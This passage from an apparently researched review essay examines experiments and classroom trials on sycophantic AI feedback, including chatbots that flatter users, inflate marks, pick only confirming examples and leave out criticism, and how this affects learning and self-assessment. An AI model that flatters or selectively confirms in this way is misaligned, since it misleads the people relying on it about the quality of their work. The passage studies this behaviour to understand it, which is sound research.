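To isolate the effect of leniency, researchers need to change only how generous the feedback is, keeping the delay and the human or AI label the same. Naveed and Fain did this, as did Bo and colleagues, so distrust of AI can't explain the differences they found, whatever the weaknesses of their experiments. Flattery also seems to affect people whether they attribute it to a human or an AI. Cheng and colleagues report that its effects on people's judgement of personal conflicts persisted after they controlled for who people thought had written the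 advice.

### The missing test of later work

No published experiment appears to have varied the leniency of AI feedback and then given participants a new task without AI. Research on flattering AI is growing quickly, so a little-known one may exist, but none of the best-known experiments includes this test.

Bo and colleagues' quiz comes closest, because students answered it without the chatbot's help. But it covered the program they had just tried to repair, so it didn't test whether they would recognise the same error in another one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also made their final choices alone, but on the problem they had just discussed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gave 557 people feedback that tended either to confirm or to challenge their guesses about a hidden rule, then checked whether they had found that same rule.

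Other experiments do not measure the quality of people's work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, but its outcomes were social. The researchers made the neutral version by having a second model remove validating language from ordinary replies. A study that uses an unmodified chatbot as its "neutral" condition may therefore be comparing two levels of flattery.

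Research without AI already offers a suitable design for studying inflated feedback. In *Computer Self-Efficacy and Reactions to Feedback*, students completed a spreadsheet task and then read that their performance was satisfactory, read that it was not, or received a neutral message. The researchers spread the three messages evenly across students who had passed and students who had failed, then set a second task. This allows a comparison between failing students who received false praise and those who received an accurate verdict. The design would need adapting for AI because a chatbot's comment contains much more than a one-sentence verdict.

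Researchers could run an AI version by randomly assigning students to feedback from a lenient or an accurate chatbot on several essays, and letting them stop revising whenever they liked. A week or more later, the students would write a new essay alone, and teachers who didn't know which chatbot each student had used would mark it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, researchers would need about 400 students in each group, roughly eight times the number who used each version in the email study.

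## Experiments on AI use and people's judgement of their own ability

Flattering chatbots can make people more certain of what they already believe, and in one set of experiments they also led people to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence. But none of those experiments gave people inflated feedback on their own work and then asked them how good it was. People also overestimate their performance without being praised, whether or not they use AI, so a student who overrates her essay might have done so without a chatbot's flattery.

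### How agreeable evidence makes people surer

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a flattering chatbot could mislead even a perfectly logical person. The paper imagines a Bayesian learner, who gives each possible explanation a probability and adjusts it according to how well that explanation predicted each new piece of evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. The learner sees some evidence and gives each hypothesis a probability.
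2. She picks one hypothesis, favouring the likelier ones, and tells the chatbot.
3. A neutral chatbot would ignore her choice and show her examples from the real world, and with enough of them she would reach the truth. A flattering chatbot shows her examples of the kind her hypothesis predicts.
4. She treats these examples as if they were neutral, so she becomes surer of her hypothesis.

Suppose a user has to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and 40% to "any three even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. She suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12, which fits it. The narrow rule always produces sequences that rise by two, while the broad rule does so only a tenth of the time, so her odds on the narrow rule go from 1.5 to 1 to 15 to 1, or about 94%. Another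 such example takes her above 99%. A neutral chatbot would have had a 90% chance of showing her a sequence such as 14-2-30, which rules out the narrow rule.

Suppose there are 100 learners like her, and 60 suggest the narrow rule while 40 suggest the broad one. The 60 end up 94% sure of the narrow rule. Of the other 40, 36 see a sequence that rules out the narrow rule, and 4 happen to see one that rises by two and also become 94% sure of the narrow rule. The average probability for the narrow rule is therefore 64 × 0.94 / 100, or 60%, the same as at the start. Everyone is now at least 94% sure of their answer, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

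Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. If d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

because the learners' own beliefs determine which examples they see. Across the group, each kind of example turns up exactly as often as they already expected, so the average can't move.

The argument assumes that the learner thinks the examples are neutral, but not that she is vain or wants to be right. If she knew the chatbot always picked examples to fit her suggestion, she would expect 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so she would stay at 60%. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have partly discounted ordinary flattery in this way.

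A chatbot can also make someone overconfident without praising them or saying anything false. If the student with the Reformation essay asks for more support, it could offer Wittenberg, Nuremberg and Strasbourg, which all had printers and turned Protestant. Each example is accurate, but if the chatbot leaves out Cologne, which had printers and stayed Catholic, the examples make her more confident in a bad argument.

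### A test with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with the same 2-4-6 puzzle. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then provided the other sequences, with different instructions for different groups. All the chatbots that had instructions about sequences gave sequences that fit the true rule.

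| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confidence in the ordinary-chatbot group rose by only 5.4 points, but it probably ended above 60 on average, although 94% of the group had the wrong rule. Confidence in the random group fell by almost 57 points, so it must have averaged at least that much at the start. The ordinary-chatbot group had seen the same first sequence and presumably started at about the same level.

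The clearest difference in discovery was between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 34). The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the gap is too big for this to matter much. Their planned comparison, between fitting and contradicting sequences, showed a clear difference only in confidence. The difference in discovery, 8.4% with fitting sequences and 14.1% with contradicting ones, could easily be chance. About 16% of the random group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences.

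A fifth chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so open flattery did no more visible harm than the ordinary chatbot. The choice of sequences seems to have mattered more in this task than the compliments.

The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because most people's first guess is too narrow, so sequences that fit the guess also fit the true rule and can never expose the mistake. Participants also rated a guess about numbers after about five minutes, which is quite different from judging their own ability.

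### Flattery and ratings of oneself

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that flattery changes how people see themselves. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with flattering chatbots strengthened participants' belief that they were better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy.

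The conversations, however, were about politics, not anyone's work. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version that affirmed their views or one that questioned them, while a control group chatted about dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and healthcare.

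The effects on political attitudes were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that people's certainty rose by about 4 percentage points and the extremity of their views by 2.7. The ordinary GPT-4o didn't clearly make views more extreme, whereas in the number puzzle the ordinary GPT-5.1 raised confidence almost as much as a chatbot built to agree.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how certain and extreme participants' views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is consistent with the number puzzle, where the harm came from selected examples. If feedback on work follows the same pattern, leaving out criticism would distort a student's view of her essay more than adding a few superlatives would.

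A few minutes of conversation can't have made anyone more intelligent, so the higher self-ratings must come from the chatbot's behaviour. But without an intelligence test, there is no way to tell whose ratings were most accurate. It is also hard to predict whether feedback on work would have a larger effect. Unlike agreement about gun control, praise for an essay bears directly on the writer's ability, but a student can also compare that praise with years of grades.

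An experiment by Cheng and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing self-assessment. In it, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to an unflattering one, an increase of 25%. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, whether the model's tone was warm or neutral made no clear difference to this effect, which also suggests that content matters more than tone. Still, being in the right is a moral judgement, and people can feel more justified in a conflict without thinking any better of their own abilities.

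### Two measures of self-assessment accuracy

People can misjudge how many of their answers are right, or fail to tell which ones are right. For example, two students might each get 13 of 20 questions right. One guesses that she got 17, but she felt least sure about the seven she got wrong. The other guesses 13, but she felt equally sure about every answer.

The first student has a *bias* of 17 − 13 = +4. The second has no bias, but she doesn't know which answers to check because she lacks *sensitivity*, the ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Researchers often measure sensitivity by AUC, which here is the chance that a person was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

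Marks that are always too high by the same amount would lead a student who believes them to overestimate her ability. Praise that hardly varies with quality, as in the Spanish computer science course, gives her little help in telling her good work from her bad.

Large overestimates and underestimates can average out to a bias near zero, as they did with AI marks, so some studies also report the correlation between the scores people think they got and their actual scores.

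### Overestimation without praise

AI might inflate people's view of themselves without flattering them, if they mistake its contribution for their own. The study most often cited for this is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In it, 246 Americans worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test with GPT-4o open alongside, and had to send it at least one message about each problem.

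Participants using the AI got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked alone. On average, they estimated that they had solved 16.5. The paper reports a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, although both figures are about 3.5 before rounding.

Participants were using GPT-4o to solve problems and hadn't asked it to assess them, so flattery is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that they took credit for its work is also weak. Their estimate of how many problems they could have solved without AI was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it. Both figures are probably too high, given the 9.5 in the earlier sample, but working with the AI didn't raise the estimate.

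What participants clearly did overrate was the AI. Afterwards they thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when in repeated runs it averaged 13.65. Someone who believes that, and mostly accepts its answers, will naturally expect a joint score of 16 or 17. (This mistake may not last. Current models would probably solve nearly all 20 problems, and then an estimate of 16.5 would be too low.)

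The second study gives an even better reason for doubt, because it recruited the groups with and without AI at the same time and offered both extra pay for accurate estimates.

| 452 participants | With GPT-4o | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Sensitivity (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much, and neither group was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI raised people's scores, and their estimates rose by about the same amount. The headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore claims more than this comparison supports.

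Without AI, the weakest scorers overrated themselves far more than the strongest did (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but this difference was smaller with AI. In both studies, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

Other experiments also found little sign that people mistake AI's help for their own skill. Lira and colleagues' participants wrote better letters after practising with an AI tool but didn't rate their writing more highly. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups guessed too low on average. The group that had worked without AI guessed 0.93 questions too low and the group with AI alone guessed 0.53 too low, but chance could explain the differences among the five groups. Whether people guess too high or too low evidently depends on the test,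 so without a comparison group, an overestimate among AI users is weak evidence that AI caused it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, describes two more ways AI could raise confidence without praise. In one experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. A long, confident comment could therefore make a student surer of her essay even if it contains no praise. However, neither experiment tested feedback on people's own work.

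### AI users who underrated themselves

A statistics course at the University of Tehran produced the opposite result. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) divided students into three groups for their practice assignments. One group worked without AI, one could use a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for hints and reasoning instead of answers. All students took the quizzes and the final exam without help.

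After each topic, students rated their understanding from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied the rating by ten and subtracted the quiz score, so a positive difference means the student was overconfident.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | Guided use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on the last topic | +17.4 | -14.4 | -1.0 |
| Gap on the final exam | +7.7 | -8.3 | +4.0 |
| Correlation of self-rating with final exam score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

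On the last topic, students who could use the chatbot freely averaged 57 on the quiz and rated their understanding at only about 4 out of 10. Those without AI averaged 50 and rated theirs at nearly 7.

Students may have become more modest after watching a chatbot solve problems they couldn't, or they may have realised they had skipped the hard part of the practice. The study tested neither explanation. Its chatbot was meant to help with assignments, so the result doesn't show how students react when AI marks their work.

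The weak correlation between students' self-ratings and their exam scores is more worrying than the average gap between the two. Students who could use AI freely weren't overconfident on average, but their self-ratings were a poor guide to who would do well in the exam. If this is right, a teacher who looked only for overconfidence would miss the problem, because students who underrate or overrate themselves make poor decisions about what to study.

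These results come from only 37 students, about a dozen in each group, so the true correlation for free use could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.7. The researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random, and later moved four students between the two AI groups because of how they had actually used the chatbot. Also, students who rate themselves 7 may not expect to score 70%, so a harder quiz would make everyone look more overconfident. This affects all three groups alike, so it can't explain the differences between them.

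To reconcile such results, Koch proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of what people produce, how well they understand it, how good they think they are, and how accurate that opinion is. People who judge themselves by polished output would tend to overrate themselves, while those with other evidence, such as expertise or outside feedback, would be less likely to. This is plausible, and it fits the Tehran students, who had regular quizzes. But the theory can explain overconfidence and underconfidence almost equally well, so researchers need to test it by predicting in advance which will occur.

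### Self-assessment over months

No published study appears to have tracked how people judge their own ability over months of AI feedback on their work. The closest is probably *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% of answers were right, but participants' belief that their answers were correct was 35 percentage points higher.

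That is a large gap, but the study can't show that AI caused it or that it grew with use. The study had no group without AI, each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, and some participants joined or left between surveys. Participants also judged solutions they had reached with ChatGPT's help, which is different from judging an essay that ChatGPT has praised.

The effect of many months of use is hard to predict from experiments that last a few minutes. Batista and Griffiths's argument implies that each agreeable reply should make a student more certain, as long as she takes it as new evidence. But a student whose teacher keeps giving her lower marks than the chatbot does may learn to discount the chatbot's marks.

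## Classroom trials of AI feedback

Students usually improve a draft about as much with AI feedback as with a teacher's comments, and sometimes more. The evidence that they learn more is much weaker, and in one large trial, students whose courses came with an AI tutor got lower grades. None of the trials described here varied how generous the AI's feedback was, so they can't show how inflated feedback affects students, though a few recorded how much the AI praised or how high it marked. Some trials assessed a revised draft, others a later piece of work or a course grade.

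### Better revisions without better test scores

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed trial, with 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American public university. Students wrote two essays and revised each one after a teaching assistant commented on the first draft. For one essay, chosen at random, the teaching assistant wrote the comments alone. For the other, the teaching assistant used FeedbackWriter, a program in which GPT-4o checked the draft against each item of a detailed rubric and suggested comments. Teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and students saw only what a teaching assistant had approved.

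On average, essays gained 23 percentage points on the rubric after AI-assisted comments and 17 after ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues put the advantage at 0.50 SD after adjusting for the first draft and other differences. (The unadjusted gap between the two gains is closer to 0.4 SD.)

The true advantage may be smaller, because GPT-4o also scored the final drafts, using the same rubric and procedure that had produced the suggestions. An expert who checked 60 essays by hand agreed with about 85% of its judgements. If GPT-4o wrongly marks an essay as failing to explain who bears the burden of a tax, a student with AI-assisted comments may read this and add a sentence that raises her score without improving the essay. Assistants overruled 11% of the model's judgements, so they probably caught some of these mistakes, but not all.

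After handing in the final draft, students took a test on the same economic concepts, and the graders did not know which comments each student had received. AI-assisted comments made no clear difference to test scores, with an estimated effect of -0.7 percentage points (95% interval from about -2.0 to +0.6). This estimate holds the quality of the final draft constant, so it excludes anything students learned by revising better. Based on the researchers' figures, that learning would add less than half a point (5 × 0.09), so the total effect is still close to zero.

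Lu and colleagues suggest that students got too little practice, since an essay may give a student only one chance to use each concept. A trial that ended with the revised draft would have shown a clear success.

The trial also provides unusually good data on leniency. The researchers had another model sort the comments on first drafts by type and rate their quality, after checking its labels against their own.

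| Comments on first drafts | With AI suggestions | Assistants alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of praise per essay | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Problems named per essay | 4.07 | 3.61 |
| Solutions suggested per essay | 5.49 | 4.82 |
| Share with a supportive tone | 97% | 81% |
| Share judged accurate | 98% | 96% |

The AI-assisted comments were friendlier but covered at least as many problems. The praise count may be too low, because assistants added an average of 3.7 positive AI comments to each first draft of the second essay, according to the program's logs. The labelling model may have classed many of these as summaries. Still, FeedbackWriter offered a positive comment only when it rated the essay as meeting the relevant rubric item, so this praise should have reflected the quality of the work much better than the praise in the Spanish computer science course did.

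Assistants described the AI as stricter than themselves and preferred this. One said that if the AI wrongly called something good, "I might skip over something." Students' final drafts were slightly better when assistants had used more of the AI's criticisms, but the number of positive AI comments made no difference. Assistants chose how many suggestions to use, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the trial's main result.

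The trial tested strict AI feedback, with a detailed rubric and a human check. A student who pastes her essay into a chatbot and asks for feedback has neither. Even in the trial, some of the AI's comments were too indirect. One student had written "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". GPT-4o's suggested comment praised the student for identifying the role of substitutes and asked how the essay might explore it further. An assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Assistants explained that without such hints, a student who was nearly right might think she had already met the requirement. Leading questions, like praise, can therefore leave a student unaware of what is wrong with her answer.

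### Feedback from a hidden source

*Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) reports a trial in London that randomly assigned 110 economics undergraduates to comments from an instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. The instructor marked and commented on every assignment without knowing which group each student was in. The researchers then replaced the comments for two of the groups with ChatGPT's before releasing them. Students didn't know who had written their comments, and AI comments didn't arrive any sooner, which removed two of the problems that make comparisons with teachers hard to interpret.

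The outcome was the mark a human gave the next assignment. This is a harder test than marking a revised draft but an easier one than marking an unrelated task, because the assignments were linked. Second-year students, for example, turned a research proposal into a finished project.

Among students who opened their feedback, those with ChatGPT 4's comments scored 0.08 SD lower on the next assignment than those with the instructor's comments, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval -0.31 to +0.14). Those with ChatGPT 3.5's comments scored 0.26 SD lower than the instructor's group, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both models are long out of date, but the difference between their results fits the idea that the quality of the comments matters even when students can't tell who wrote them.

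The researchers also had both models mark the students' work. On average, ChatGPT 4's marks were 0.9 SD above the instructor's and ChatGPT 3.5's were 1.3 SD above, but both models marked the second-year research proposals far more harshly than the instructor did. Students never saw the AI marks. They got ChatGPT's comments with a human mark, so a student with a pleasant comment and a 45 still knew her work was weak. The trial therefore can't show what would have happened if students had also seen the AI's marks. The researchers also didn't measure how generous the comments were.

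Non-White students seemed to do worse with AI comments. The effect of ChatGPT 4's comments on their next mark was 0.54 SD lower than for White students. Tan and colleagues found that models change their comments when a prompt mentions a student's race, but ChatGPT was given only anonymous scripts in this trial, so a racial label can't be the reason. The trial's researchers tested several characteristics in a small sample, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

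### Better comments and similar essays

*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 70 graduate students wrote an argumentative essay, received feedback and revised it. One group got a teacher's feedback. The other two got AI feedback, one from a plain request and the other from a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The researchers rated both the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into parts such as claims, evidence and rebuttals.

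The step-by-step AI feedback got the highest ratings, but students who received it didn't improve their essays clearly more than the others. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, because essays improved by similar amounts in the teacher's group and the AI groups. With only about 23 students per group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.8 SD.

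Students may have ignored some of the advice. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know the source of each comment rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing, compared with less than 20% of instructors' comments. If students reject good AI criticism this often, the quality of the feedback is a poor predictor of its effect. Rejecting AI comments could also protect them from inflated feedback, but only if they reject praise as readily as criticism, which neither study tested.

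The quality of the AI feedback, unlike that of the teacher's feedback, was also associated with the quality of the student's original essay. A school that checks an AI tool on a few typical essays could therefore misjudge how well the tool serves its weakest or strongest students.

### After the AI help stops

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from a trial that predates ChatGPT. In *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024), students in ten courses reviewed study materials written by other students. Software checked each review and prompted the reviewer to improve it if it was vague, lacked suggestions or repeated the reviewer's earlier comments.

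Everyone had these prompts for four weeks. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,625 students to keep the prompts, lose them, get a checklist instead, or have both. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* that students who lost the prompts wrote shorter, less relevant reviews that repeated more of their earlier comments, although they didn't spend clearly less time on them. Darvishi and colleagues concluded that the checklist partly made up for the loss of the prompts, but Hedrih describes the reviews written with the checklist alone as similarly poor. Adding the checklist to the prompts brought no clear benefit.

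Four weeks of prompting therefore didn't teach students to write reviews as good on their own as those written with the prompts. The trial had no group that had never used the prompts, so it can't show whether they made students worse reviewers. The students may have returned to their old standard, or kept a small part of what they had learned. Several of the measures, such as repetition of earlier comments, also closely resembled what the software checked, which favoured the group that kept the prompts.

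Students saw these prompts only when a review fell short, so the prompts were the opposite of inflated feedback. Students can evidently come to rely on accurate criticism as well as on flattery. A chatbot that points out every fault in a draft could still leave a student unable to find faults herself.

Later trials suggest that this problem is common but not inevitable. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 20 studies with strong causal evidence and found that AI improved students' maths practice, programming projects and writing while they had access to it, but results were mixed once they worked without it. According to a 2026 OECD report cited in *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the gains often disappear and sometimes reverse when access ends. But the people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool still wrote better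 letters without it a day later.

The design of the tool seems to matter. Fesler and colleagues found more promise in tutors that guide students through the steps of a problem than in general chatbots that give answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested AI tutoring with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practising maths on a computer. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when the AI was part of a system that required pupils to master each exercise. Even these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material from the first exercise, which the pupils had practised.

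### The Maryland tutor and lower grades

The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The courses ranged from science to the humanities. Instructors could add a study assistant based on GPT-4o to the course website and choose which course materials it used. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to offer it.

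Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the tutor than in other sections of the same course. Students with the tutor also visited the course website on fewer days (by 0.51 SD) and participated much less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (by 0.90 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to attend college.

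The result is less certain than one would expect from a trial of 2,379 students. The researchers randomised instructors rather than students, so the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of instructors. There were 30, and the comparison within courses used only some of them. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD, with a p-value below 0.10 but apparently not below the usual 0.05. The 95% interval would therefore range from just past zero to a loss of about 0.6 SD, with zero included.

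Grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. The Naval Academy research found that some instructors grade much more generously than others. With so few instructors, the tutor group could have had more of the strict ones by chance, even in comparisons between sections of the same course. If online activities counted towards the grade, lower participation could also have reduced grades directly, whether or not students learned less. Some of the fall in website visits was harmless, since students could ask the tutor about a deadline instead of looking it up.

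The trial provides very little evidence about inflated feedback, because the researchers tested access to a tutor and students rarely asked it to judge their work. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Generous comments on such a small share of requests are very unlikely to explain a loss of a third of a standard deviation.

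The tutor may have harmed students by replacing other help. Students who used it were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions about the course. Students chose whether to use the tutor, so the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the change. If it did, an AI model could deprive students of a teacher's honest criticism even when its own feedback isn't inflated.

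Other studies of tutors have had better results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for an exam. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. These students were preparing for one exam with a clear reward for doing well, while the Maryland students had a whole semester in which to put off reading.

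Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on a state test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The researchers didn't randomly assign pupils to use it, so the difference may be due to keener pupils practising more.

### Meta-analyses of AI in education

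The trial results vary widely, and most meta-analyses of AI in education are of limited help because they pool very different uses of AI and include many weak studies. The most relevant one, *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025, *Educational Psychology*), combined 41 studies with 4,813 students.

Students who received AI feedback performed 0.25 SD better than those who received human feedback, but the 95% interval runs from -0.11 to +0.60, so the average difference could be zero. Students rated AI feedback 0.20 SD lower, but that difference could also be due to chance. Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. The interval supports the slightly stronger claim that AI feedback is unlikely to be much worse on average.

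That average may not apply to any particular classroom. Among studies of language and writing, 95% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 95%). AI feedback probably helped much more than human feedback in some courses and less in others. Some studies also compared AI feedback with comments from other students, while others compared it with comments from teachers, and a tool that helps as much as a classmate's comments may not help as much as a teacher's.

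Kaliisa and colleagues compared sources of feedback, not degrees of leniency, but they describe one study that is relevant to leniency. In it, Chinese teachers of English compared ChatGPT's comments on argumentative essays with their own. ChatGPT wrote more and gave more instructions and praise, while the teachers more often gave information or asked questions. If comments like ChatGPT's were common in the pooled studies, the AI feedback that matched human feedback on average was already fairly generous.

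An older meta-analysis they cite found that feedback in computer-based teaching had an average effect of 0.80 SD in studies that tested students immediately and 0.35 SD in studies that delayed the test. The two figures come from different studies, but a trial that ends on the day of the feedback probably overstates how much students retain.

Broader meta-analyses are much less reliable. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors re-examined 1,840 results from 67 of them. They found severe publication bias, meaning studies with favourable results were much more likely to be published. Correcting for this bias cut the average benefit by about two thirds, to 0.20 SD (plausible range 0.00 to 0.32).

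Their estimates also imply that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from -1.5 to +1.9 standard deviations. If effects follow a bell curve, about two in five would be negative. Some of that spread must come from poor studies, because few teaching methods change learning by more than one standard deviation in either direction. Studies published since 2023, when language models became common, had no better results than earlier ones.

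An audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, suggests how so many weak results accumulated. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that O'Neill examined 14 of 39 meta-analyses, all of which had reported substantial benefits, and found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. A journal has retracted one of the 39. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions, a comparison that would favour almost any kind of teaching.

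Reviews that accept only strong research designs include few studies. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review from November, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. According to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), the review found some uses of AI more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools.

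The same review found better evidence for AI that helps teachers. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) writes that AI can help teachers give better feedback, but students may lose motivation when they know their teacher used it. FeedbackWriter is a good example of AI improving teachers' feedback, although the students who received that feedback did no better on the test.

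### Why inflated feedback can beat no feedback

AI feedback can be too generous and still improve a student's work, because even a flattering comment may point out a real fault. GPT-5's reviews of research papers, for example, combined inflated scores with dozens of concerns. Lu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI feedback improved middle-school students' revisions and motivation compared with no feedback. This is good evidence that the feedback contained something useful, but it doesn't show that the feedback assessed the quality of the work accurately.

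Fast feedback also helps because students can use it before the deadline. Suppose the student with the Reformation essay has made five mistakes, the worst of which is confusing sequence with cause. If she reread the draft herself, she would find one small mistake. Her teacher would find all five but couldn't return the essay until two weeks after the deadline. A chatbot could respond tonight. A generous one would call the essay compelling and mention two small mistakes, and she would fix those and stop, whereas an accurate one would name all five.

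| Feedback | Mistakes fixed before the deadline | Mistakes she knows about for her next essay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Generous chatbot, tonight | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher, after the deadline | 1 | 5 |
| Accurate chatbot, tonight | 5 | 5 |

A trial that compared the generous chatbot with no feedback would show that the chatbot helped the student fix one mistake. If the trial also compared the chatbot with the teacher, the chatbot would come out better on the essay the student handed in and worse on her next one. Neither comparison would measure the harm from inflation, which is the difference between the generous chatbot and the accurate one. In this example, that difference is three unfixed mistakes, including the one that ruins her argument.

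The numbers are invented, but the trials have the same limitation. Even when AI feedback does better than no feedback or late feedback, inflation could still have caused a large loss. A negative result wouldn't prove that the feedback was inflated, since the comments could be wrong, vague or ignored.

Inflated feedback can also be worse than none. If the chatbot had pointed out no mistakes and the student had trusted its praise, she might not have reread the draft or fixed anything. Whether the feedback helps depends on what she would have done without it. A teacher with 150 pupils can't comment on every draft, so the alternative is often no feedback, and inflated feedback that identifies a couple of faults is an improvement. But if she stops asking her teacher questions because the chatbot is easier to reach, as some of the Maryland students may have done, she loses comments like the one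 about Cologne and gets comments like the one calling her thesis confident.

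## Tests of ways to reduce inflation

Researchers have tried training users, having teachers check marks, and reviewing AI feedback automatically. None of the tests described here shows that less inflated feedback makes people better at working alone. One remedy did improve unaided performance, but it did so by getting people to ask AI for fewer complete answers. Having teachers check marks gave less protection than schools might expect. When teachers reviewed a mark that was three points too high, their own marks were still almost two points off on average.

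### Training people who use AI

Training users doesn't require a new AI system. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little chatbot experience worked with GPT-4o on four puzzles about which items matter most for survival. They ranked the items alone, discussed them with the chatbot, and submitted a final ranking, which the researchers compared with an expert one.

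After two puzzles, all 60 participants watched a video that warned about sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 watched one on how to counter flattery, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

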